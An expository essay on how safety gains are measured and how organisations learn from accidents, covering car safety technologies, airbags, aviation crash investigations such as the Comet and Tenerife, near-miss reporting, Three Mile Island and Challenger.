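One way to estimate how well seat belts work is to compare the deaths of drivers and front-seat passengers in the same cars. Suppose 55 drivers died for every 100 passengers when only the driver wore a belt, and 100 drivers died for every 100 passengers when neither did. Because each driver and passenger went through the same crash, the comparison accounts for crash severity. In this invented example, the belt cut the driver's risk of death by 45 per cent, which is also NHTSA's estimate for modern belts in cars.

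The second step works backwards from recorded deaths. If a device prevents a share *e* of deaths, then *N* deaths among people who used it correspond to *N* / (1 − *e*) deaths without it. With *e* at 0.45, 100 deaths among belted people correspond to about 182 without belts, so the belts saved about 82 people. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) applies this calculation to each death in the census, removing one device at a time, newest first. In its example, 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with airbags. Without airbags, 510 would have died. If belts were also removed, 879 would have died, and with old rigid steering columns as well, 1,000 would have died.

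Kahane estimates that car safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts and 79,989 by collapsible steering columns. NHTSA's later *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the number of deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019 at more than 860,000. Carmakers fitted some of these devices before they had to. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes about 63 per cent of the benefits to federal requirements and the rest to voluntary fitting.

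Kahane also separates the effect of better cars from that of other changes, such as safer roads, better medicine and an older driving population. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent from 1960 to 2012. He estimates that vehicle technology alone would have cut the rate by 56 per cent, and the other changes alone by 57 per cent. Together, these reductions leave about 19 per cent of the 1960 rate (0.44 × 0.43). He calculates the second figure by removing the effect of vehicle technology from the total fall, so an error in the first figure would also change the second.

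Most of the gain from other changes came between 1965 and 1975, while most of the gain from vehicle technologies came after 1984. Cars had come with seat belts for years by then, but most people didn't wear them. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them, and other states followed. Kahane's estimate of lives saved by all vehicle technologies rises from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988.

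### Early airbags

Low belt use also shaped the first airbags. In the federal test, a car hit a wall at 30 miles an hour with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man inside. To catch the dummy before it hit the steering wheel or dashboard, the bag had to inflate in about a twentieth of a second, and the bag came out at up to 200 miles an hour. In 1991 Congress required airbags for drivers and front passengers in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

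A child might be much closer to the airbag than the crash-test dummy was. Hard braking could throw an unbelted child against the dashboard just before the airbag inflated, and a rear-facing baby seat put the infant's head inches from the airbag cover. Short drivers who sat close to the wheel faced a similar danger. Engineers at General Motors had warned about the danger to children since the 1970s, but nobody knew how often it would be fatal.

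NHTSA has a team that investigates selected crashes in depth. From 1993 it found children who had died of head and neck injuries in crashes that would otherwise have been too slow to hurt anyone badly. In 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues, using the census, reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that passenger airbags cut deaths among front passengers in frontal crashes by 18 per cent overall, but that about a third more children under ten died than expected.

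Officials told parents to put children in the back seat and allowed switches to turn off some passenger bags. In 1997 NHTSA also relaxed its test so that makers could fit weaker bags, and most did so within two years. A rule issued in 2000 added tests with dummies of infants, young children and a small woman. Makers met it with bags that stay off when a child is in the seat or inflate more gently. The Insurance Institute counts more than 290 deaths from frontal airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, nearly nine in ten of them in vehicles built before 1998. Kahane estimates that frontal airbags had saved 42,856 people by the end of 2012. The early bags therefore greatly benefited adults, even though passenger bags made the front seat more dangerous for young children.

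Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can break down after years of heat and humidity. It then burns too fast and bursts the inflator's metal case. Carmakers recalled about 67 million of these inflators in the United States, where the fragments had killed more than two dozen people. Crash tests on new cars could not have revealed the fault because it took years to develop.

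### Did drivers cancel out the benefit?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" that the standards had saved no lives overall. Driving fast saves time but risks injury, so if a belt or a padded dashboard lowers that risk, drivers have less reason to drive slowly. Deaths equal the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in each, so if a device cuts that chance by 10 per cent, an 11 per cent rise in crashes cancels the benefit. Some of the extra victims would be pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect.

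Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He then used it to project what the 1972 rate would have been without the new devices. Engineering studies implied that this rate would be about 20 per cent higher than the actual one, but the two were close. Fewer car occupants died than the model predicted, but more pedestrians did.

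Peltzman's data ended too early to settle whether safety devices reduced deaths. Kahane later estimated that the devices prevented only about 5 per cent of occupant deaths in 1972, because many old cars were still on the road and few people wore belts. The overall death rate fell by about 6 per cent in both 1970 and 1971, so a seven-year projection could easily miss an effect of that size. Peltzman's result is good evidence against the engineers' figure of 20 per cent, but much weaker evidence that the devices had no effect.

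Kahane's totals cannot refute Peltzman either, because Kahane assumed that people would have driven the same way without the devices. Comparisons between cars or states provide better evidence. In 1981 Leon Robertson found that cars built to the federal standards had lower occupant death rates than older cars and did not kill more pedestrians. In "The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied the spread of state belt laws between 1983 and 1997. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths among occupants, though by less than officials had claimed, with no significant rise in deaths among people outside the cars.

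Partial offsetting is easier to believe, especially for devices that a driver can feel working. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted part of its fleet with antilock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard. Observers found that drivers with the new brakes took corners more sharply and left smaller gaps, and that they had about as many crashes as the other drivers. Kahane counted only devices that NHTSA had found to reduce deaths by a statistically significant amount, which excluded antilock brakes. Offsetting is less likely with a collapsible steering column, because drivers can't feel it working and few know they have one.

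Driving habits can still outweigh years of better design. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11 per cent fewer miles than in 2019, yet 7 per cent more people died in crashes. By 2021 the death rate was 24 per cent above its 2019 level, although most of the cars on the road were the same.

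## Aviation: investigating every crash

In 2024 the world's airlines had seven fatal accidents, about as many as American drivers have in two hours. Statisticians can learn little from sorting so few accidents by cause. The National Research Council noted that the share of jet losses caused mainly by maintenance was more than three times as high in the ten years to 1996 as over the whole jet age. But only three accidents in that decade were in this category, and the increase would have disappeared if investigators had chosen a different main cause for two of them. Because crashes are too rare for the statistical approach NHTSA takes to road deaths, aviation officials try to learn as much as they can from each one.

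Early investigators did not always look beyond the pilot for a cause. According to *Air accident error prediction* (2019), the first recorded British inquiry concerned a monoplane that stalled and fell 200 feet at Brooklands in 1912. A Royal Aero Club committee blamed the pilot, much as American police later blamed drivers.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. BOAC, Britain's state airline, began flying passengers on it in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to withstand an air pressure difference of 8¼ pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than usual.

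On 10 January 1954, a Comet known as Yoke Peter, from the last letters of its registration, was climbing away from Rome when its crew's radio message to another aircraft broke off mid-sentence. The plane fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Lord Cohen, a judge, later led the public inquiry. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes the official response almost day by day.

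BOAC stopped its Comet flights at once. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the certifying body listed everything that might have destroyed the aircraft, including engine fire, vibrating control surfaces, a blown-out window and metal fatigue in the wings. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads that the metal could easily bear once. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, but engineers modified the Comets to guard against each possibility. The committee did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because gusts bend a wing many times on every flight while a cabin is pressurized only once, and de Havilland had put a test cabin through 18,000 pressure cycles.

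The minister's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found the cause, but told him that "everything humanly possible has been done". Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April a second one, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Yoke Peter had also broken up after leaving Rome, at about the same point in its flight and at about the same height. The minister then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The modifications could protect passengers only from causes that the committee took seriously, and the committee had set aside the real cause because of a reassuring test.

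Sir Arnold Hall, head of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government laboratory at Farnborough, tested a whole cabin. Workers built a tank around the fuselage of another Comet, Yoke Uncle, and filled both with water. They pumped more water into the cabin until it reached its normal flying pressure, then released the pressure and started again, while jacks bent the wings as gusts would. Each cycle simulated a three-hour flight in five minutes, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. Hall's team used water for the same reason as the boiler inspectors of 1852. A cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

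Yoke Uncle's cabin split after 1,830 cycles in the tank. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, so the cabin had lasted 3,060 cycles in total, less than a third of what de Havilland expected.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's expected working life | about 10,000 |
| De Havilland's test section, at failure in 1953 | about 18,000 |
| Yoke Uncle, at failure in the tank | 3,060 |
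| Yoke Peter, when lost | 1,290 |
| Yoke Yoke, when lost | 900 |

Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, still had doubts, because he thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. Percy Walker of the RAE said that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress could vary by at least nine to one, and these three varied by little more than three to one. The weakest aircraft in a fleet also tend to fail first, so the first two to fail should have had shorter lives than most.

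The wreckage was stronger evidence. Navy crews searched the seabed with television cameras, which nobody had used for this purpose before, and raised about 70 per cent of Yoke Peter. The RAE's investigators reasoned that pieces thrown out by a bursting cabin would lie further back along the flight path. They had that area trawled, and an Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof. Paint and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while the wings were still attached to the aircraft, so the cabin had burst first, in more or less normal flight.

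De Havilland's own test had misled everyone because engineers had first raised the pressure in the test section to twice the working level to prove its strength. This stretched the most heavily loaded metal, at the corners of the windows, slightly too far to spring back fully. When they released the pressure, the surrounding skin did spring back and squeezed the corners. Normal pressure then had to undo that squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so they carried less stress than the same corners on a Comet in service. Yoke Uncle had never been pressurized to more than about a third above its working level. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which may have changed the stresses further. Cohen called the early stretching at least a partial explanation.

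The first tear in Yoke Peter started at one of two small roof windows that covered radio aerials, probably at the edge of a bolt hole near a corner. Yoke Uncle split from the corner of a cabin window. The Comet's windows had rounded corners, though people often say it crashed because they were square. Corners do concentrate stress, but Cohen blamed the high stress around all the openings, which bolt holes and small cracks raised further. De Havilland had estimated 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. The RAE's measurements indicated more than 40,000 at the very edge, in an alloy that broke at about 65,000.

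Cohen found that de Havilland had followed good practice for its time. According to Hansard (1955), he could not give a definite cause for the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreckage. Engineers had known about metal fatigue since the 1830s but had no reliable way to test a whole cabin for it. The British rule of 1956, quoted in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, required repeated loading of a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

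### How an investigation works now

Neither Comet carried a flight recorder. David Warren, an Australian chemist who worked on the losses, realised that a recording of the crew's last words might have explained what happened. He built a prototype within a few years. The United States began to require data recorders on jets in the late 1950s and voice recorders in the 1960s. The first data recorders scratched five measurements, such as height and speed, onto metal foil, while modern ones can store more than a thousand. An armoured case protects the memory from an impact of 3,400 g and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and an attached beacon sends out pulses under water.

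Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, contains the international rules for investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted them in 1951. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation and must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the operator's country. Each may send a representative, with advisers from the airline and the manufacturers.

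Manufacturers know the most about the design and have a great deal to lose. Investigators need their drawings, test rigs and engineers, as the RAE needed de Havilland's. In the United States, manufacturers join the investigation as parties, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) directs their work. They help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but the board writes the analysis. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers.

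Crash investigators need to be independent of the regulator because the regulator may have approved the faulty part or overlooked a warning. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 for this reason.

Under Annex 13, investigators aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Hutchinson, by contrast, named the man he held most responsible for Armagh. Pilots and mechanics have good reason to keep quiet if they expect the investigator to help convict them. US law therefore keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, though police and courts can run their own inquiries.

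Even when investigators don't assign blame, naming a single cause can mislead. The National Research Council gives the example of a United Airlines DC-10 whose engine disc broke apart over Iowa in July 1989. The fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and nearly reached the runway at Sioux City, but the plane crashed and 112 of the 296 people on board died. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the airline's inspections, which had missed a crack in the disc, didn't allow enough for human error. But the crack had grown from a flaw in the original metal that other inspectors had missed, and the aircraft's designers had put all three sets of hydraulic lines where debris could reach them.

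Investigators use their findings to make safety recommendations, but they usually cannot order the changes they propose. They also investigate the gravest near misses, which Annex 13 calls serious incidents. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) examined 126 accidents and 279 incidents in commercial and emergency-service flying in the twenty years to mid-2023, and made recommendations after 65 of the accidents and 116 of the incidents, according to its *30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025). In one incident, an Airbus A340-600 lost power in one engine and began to lose it in another because fuel had stopped moving between its tanks. The pilots had received no warning that the tanks feeding those engines were running dry, but the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam. The AAIB's six recommendations led Airbus to redesign the fuel systems of two aircraft types, and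 European officials to require independent low-fuel warnings on new large aircraft.

An airworthiness directive is much stronger. A regulator uses it to order every operator of an aircraft type to inspect, repair or change something by a deadline, and nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply.

| Step | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Notifying the other countries | Annex 13 requires it, unless a country has told ICAO that its practice differs |
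| Collecting wreckage, recordings and testimony | National law gives investigators the power to do this |
| Preliminary report | Due to ICAO and the countries involved within 30 days |
| Final report | Due within 12 months if possible; otherwise the investigators publish a statement on each anniversary |
| Safety recommendation | The authority that receives it must reply, normally within 90 days, but may refuse |
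| Airworthiness directive | Binding on operators |

Aviation investigators, like Britain's railway inspectors before 1889, can therefore recommend changes but not require them, although in aviation a separate regulator can compel the companies to act. The regulator may still take years to do so. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on a TWA Boeing 747 near New York, killing 230 people. By December the NTSB had recommended measures to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require airlines to fit equipment for this until 2008, after its own engineers had developed a system cheap and light enough to use.

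### Training crews to speak up

The Comet inquiry dealt with metal, but by the 1970s investigators were examining many sound aircraft that their crews had flown into disaster.

On 27 March 1977 a bomb closed the airport at Las Palmas, in the Canary Islands. Controllers diverted its traffic to Los Rodeos on Tenerife, which had one runway and no ground radar. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway. Then fog came down, hiding a Pan Am Boeing 747 that was still taxiing along the runway towards a KLM 747 standing at one end.

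The KLM captain was a senior instructor, and Dutch limits on working hours would soon have grounded his crew for the night. He began to take off without clearance. His co-pilot had stopped him from doing the same thing shortly before, but this time told the tower that they were "now at take-off". The controller thought this meant they were waiting in position. He replied "OK" and told them to stand by, just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two calls interfered, so the KLM crew heard mostly a squeal. Their flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway. The captain said it had, and nobody questioned him further. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

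Mínguez Barroso and Muñoz-Marrón (2023), in *Major Air Disasters*, name the unauthorised take-off as the main cause, but list many others, including damaged runway lights, two overwhelmed controllers and the captain's lack of recent flying. One simple remedy was to restrict the use of the word "take-off". Controllers and pilots now say it only when they give, repeat or cancel a take-off clearance, and otherwise say "departure".

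On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines flight 173 felt a jolt as they lowered the landing gear near Portland, Oregon. The captain circled for about an hour while he dealt with the gear and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. The co-pilot and the flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level several times but never told him plainly that he had to land. The DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb about six miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The NTSB blamed the captain for not watching the fuel, and also blamed the other two for not making him understand how low it was.

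The board recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and teaching junior officers to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a course in 1981. The training became known as crew resource management. Crews practise dividing the work so that someone always flies the aircraft. They also practise stating a concern as a specific problem, proposing an action, and repeating the concern more forcefully if the captain doesn't respond. By the late 1990s the FAA required this training at all major US airlines. The captain of the DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City credited it with helping his crew, and an off-duty instructor who worked the throttles, reach the airport.

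It is harder to show that the training prevents accidents. In "Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?" (2006), Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations. Trainees generally liked the courses, but results for learning and behavior were mixed, and the reviewers could not establish an effect on safety. Crashes are so rare that a trial comparing accident rates would need decades of flights. Still, the training addresses a failure that investigators had repeatedly documented in cockpits, and it costs little compared with redesigning an aircraft.

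### How safe airline flying has become

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has studied the risk to airline passengers since the 1970s. In "Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?" (2024), he and Jan Reig Torra divided passenger deaths worldwide by boardings, counting one boarding each time a person got on a flight.

| Period | Boardings per death | Deaths per million boardings |
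|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 2.9 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 1.3 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 0.77 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 0.37 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 0.13 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 0.07 |

By Barnett's measure, the risk has roughly halved every ten years, and a passenger in 2018–22 was about 39 times safer than one in 1968–77. The National Research Council found that the rates of fatal accidents and of destroyed aircraft among large jets improved only slightly in the twenty years to 1996. But the council counted accidents per flight, left out Soviet-built aircraft, and started its comparison after the steepest early improvement, whereas Barnett's measure gives more weight to airlines that carry many passengers.

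Fatal accidents and deaths vary widely from year to year. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counted one fatal accident and 72 deaths in 2023. In 2024 it counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or 0.17 per million, with 244 deaths on board. In 2025 a single Air India crash killed nearly as many people on board as all the accidents of 2024, and a collision near Washington killed another 67. IATA's five-year averages are steadier, with one accident, fatal or not, for every 456,000 flights in 2011–15 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–24.

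### What investigation contributed

Aircraft would have become safer even without crash investigators. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced. The FAA lets a twin-engined airliner fly three hours from the nearest suitable airport only if that type's engines shut down in flight no more than about twice in 100,000 hours. Radar, satellite navigation and better weather forecasts also removed hazards that early pilots had to accept.

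Kahane could separate the effect of better cars from other changes, but doing the same for airliners would be somewhat artificial, because crash investigators often worked out what the new equipment had to do. In June 1975 an Eastern Air Lines Boeing 727 hit the approach lights at Kennedy airport in New York during a thunderstorm, and 113 people died. Tetsuya Fujita, a meteorologist who studied the crash, concluded that a small, violent column of sinking air had spread out as it hit the ground. An aircraft that enters such a "microburst" first meets a headwind, which lifts it, so the pilot may reduce power. Seconds later it meets a tailwind, loses lift and sinks.

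Many meteorologists doubted Fujita until Doppler radar, which measures wind speed inside a storm, detected microbursts in 1978. After another microburst brought down a Delta airliner at Dallas in 1985, the FAA required airliners to carry warning equipment, and it later installed special radar at major airports. NASA attributed 26 US airline accidents and 620 deaths between 1964 and 1985 at least partly to wind shear, the sudden change of wind that microbursts produce. No microburst has brought down a US airliner since one crashed at Charlotte in 1994. Radar was the main reason for this improvement, but engineers could not have designed a microburst warning until someone had explained the crash in New York.

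Comparing countries also shows that better aircraft are only part of the explanation. Airlines in different countries buy the same Boeing and Airbus models, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk per boarding in 2018–22 was about 36 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Some airlines in the most dangerous group fly older aircraft, and some use poorer airports, so differences in investigation cannot explain the whole gap. But a country that does not inspect its airlines, train its crews well or act on recommendations gets much less benefit from a good aircraft.

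### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed into a medical hostel moments after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau leads the investigation, and Gajara's *AI-171 Crash* lists the NTSB, Boeing and the engine maker GE Aerospace among the participants.

The bureau published a preliminary report within a month. About three seconds after lift-off, the fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff", and the engines lost thrust. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The bureau did not identify the speakers or explain how the switches had moved. Many commentators soon suspected the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal, who had died in the crash.

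His father and a campaign group asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry under its supervision. They argued that nobody could trust the result without separate access to the voice recording (Mohanty, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*). The bureau replied that the law absolutely prohibited it from releasing the recording. It also said that Indian law and the treaty left no basis for a parallel investigation (Yadav, *Air India crash report likely in Oct*).

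The secrecy matters because pilots accept a microphone in the cockpit partly on the expectation that their last words won't end up on the news. But the bureau had already released part of the conversation, which threw suspicion on the two dead pilots without giving outsiders enough to judge it. The bureau also belongs to the same ministry as India's aviation regulator, so its conclusions about Indian oversight will be harder to trust than those of a separate agency such as the NTSB.

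The investigation has missed the twelve-month target too. On the first anniversary, the bureau said that the final report would follow once its work and international consultations were complete (IANS, *Ahmedabad Plane Crash*, 2026). In July the government promised the court a draft in a sealed envelope by early October (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026), but it had not delivered one by the end of that month (James, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, 2026). Such delays are common. IATA found that countries had published final reports on only 57 per cent of the accidents of 2018–23. Until a report is shared, airlines elsewhere that fly the same aircraft cannot act on its findings. On 18 November 2026 the government's lawyer told the judges that the investigation was almost finished and asked for another two to three weeks.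 They agreed, which put the next hearing in early December, almost eighteen months after the crash.

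## Near misses, and whether organisations learn from them

Airlines cannot rely on crash investigations alone, because safer flying leaves fewer crashes to learn from. Near misses are far more common, and the people involved usually survive to explain what happened. *“Free lessons” in aviation safety* (Rose, 2004) argues that incidents matter more as accidents become rare, but that an industry with few accidents may stop taking incidents seriously.

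### From precursors to accidents

A precursor is an event or condition that must occur on the way to a given kind of accident and that people can count before the accident happens. Two aircraft cannot collide, for example, unless they first come very close to each other. This gives a simple formula:

Accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) gives figures for the airport from October 2021 to December 2024.

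| Event | Number | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial take-offs and landings | 944,179 | |
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | One per 62 take-offs and landings |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | One per 179 of the encounters above |

The closest encounters happened about 26 times a year. If one in 1,000 of them led to a collision, the airport would have a collision about every 38 years, and if one in 100 did, about every four years. Nobody knew the true proportion, because there had been too few collisions to calculate it.

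The count is useful even without that figure. If a new timetable doubled the number of very close encounters from 26 a year to 52, analysts would probably notice within a year. If they counted only collisions, they might need many decades to notice the rate double from one in 38 years to one in 19.

This reasoning assumes that the chance of a precursor becoming an accident stays the same. An encounter in daylight, with both crews watching each other, is less dangerous than one at night when neither crew has seen the other aircraft, but each adds one to the count. If the airport prevented only the daylight encounters, the count might halve while the risk hardly changed. A better cockpit alarm would cut the risk without reducing the number of encounters.

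### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, thought he had found a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he wrote that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

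Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed his work, found that Heinrich's account of the ratio changed between editions of his book. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found a different ratio of ten minor injuries for each serious one.

There is little reason to expect the same ratio of minor to serious injuries for every hazard. People rarely die from slipping on a wet floor but often die from falling off a roof. A company that dries its floors will have fewer injuries, but its roofers will be in as much danger as before. Manuele cites insurance figures that fit this pattern. Between 1999 and 2003, American workplace injury claims under $2,000 fell by 34 per cent, but claims above $50,000 fell by only 7 per cent.

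In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed fifteen workers. A review panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, found that BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. But that rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with the risk of a tower full of petrol components overflowing.

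Airline data are also hard to reconcile with a general ratio, in which each airline's deaths are a fixed fraction of its incidents. In 2000 Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large US airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents per flight had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal crashes were too rare for this to be strong evidence, and careful airlines may report more of their incidents.

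Heinrich's ratio referred to accidents of the same kind, a condition his followers often dropped. The precursor formula needs it too. Close encounters between aircraft can help estimate the risk of collision, but not the risk of an engine fire.

### NASA's reporting system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in cloud, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA notes that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed a chart that did not show the height limits properly and confusion over what air traffic controllers' terms meant.

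Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting systems, the weather was clear and the crew saw the mountain in time, but the Flight Safety Foundation writes that they learned how close they had come only after landing. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning TWA's pilots.

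The FAA set up a reporting programme in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). But the FAA could suspend pilots' licences, so it paid NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

Anyone can send in a report. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 and controllers sent 266, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Analysts with aviation experience read each report and remove anything that could identify the sender. They publish some reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. If a hazard needs attention, they alert an organisation that can fix it.

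People who report also get some protection from punishment. When the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it normally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. NASA lists further conditions, including that the violation was accidental and that the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached. DOM Magazine's *Changes To The Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities For Mechanics* adds that the FAA can still put the violation on the person's file.

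NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. According to Billings, a NASA researcher, its staff sent 130 alerts in the first three months and received 108 replies, and the recipients were taking action in 70 cases. NASA has now issued more than 8,150 alerts, but says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. It rose from an average of about 2,700 a month in the late 1990s to more than 10,000 a month, while airline flying became much safer. Pilots have become more willing to report, and filing has become easier. Analysts can learn from the reports how something went wrong, but they need another source to learn how often it happens.

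Flight recorders pick up events that the crew did not notice or did not want to report. Many airlines routinely copy the data from ordinary flights and use software to find those that went outside set limits. Higgins, in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, gives the example of runway approaches that become riskier because aircraft arrive too fast or badly lined up. However, the data do not show why a pilot was flying too fast.

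Airlines worry that the FAA will use safety data against them. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official quoted in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), said that organisations needed protection from enforcement before they would share information.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve opened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it. But the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and the operators took this to mean the whole system had plenty of water. They shut down the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about twenty minutes they realised that the valve was still open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of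 full power, and its fuel was not damaged.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor and supplied similar ones to other plants. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, suggested telling operators elsewhere not to turn off the pumps too soon. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn wrote a more urgent memo, warning that the same event at full power could have damaged the fuel. Another department worried that leaving the pumps on might cause different problems. Nobody answered its questions for months, and the company sent out no new instructions.

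On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where a Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at 97 per cent of full power. The operators misread the water level and cut back the pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. A presidential commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

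The company's engineers had detected the problem, investigated it and written down a remedy thirteen months before the accident, but the operators who needed it never received it.

### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They saw similar damage on later flights. Their tests and calculations suggested that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal the joint, and they expected the second ring to work if the first failed. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, judged the risk acceptable and continued the flights.

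The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers saw something that the design did not allow for, found a reason to accept it, and then treated it as normal. Each safe flight made it easier to accept a slightly worse case the next time. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that each decision had seemed reasonable to the people who made it. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

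The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, thought NASA was wrong to claim a safety factor of three. NASA made the claim because gas had burned the rings only a third of the way to the point of failure. But the designers had not intended the rings to burn at all, so Feynman thought any erosion showed that they did not understand the joint.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast for the next morning's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. That was the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when gas had leaked past some of the O-rings. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

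When they discussed the effect of temperature, the engineers and managers had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings. Some of those flights were in warm weather, so the pattern was unclear. The presidential commission added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results, so this calculation somewhat overstates the evidence that temperature mattered. But the engineers could have made the same comparison before the launch, because they already had the records of the undamaged flights.

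### The 2025 collision near Washington

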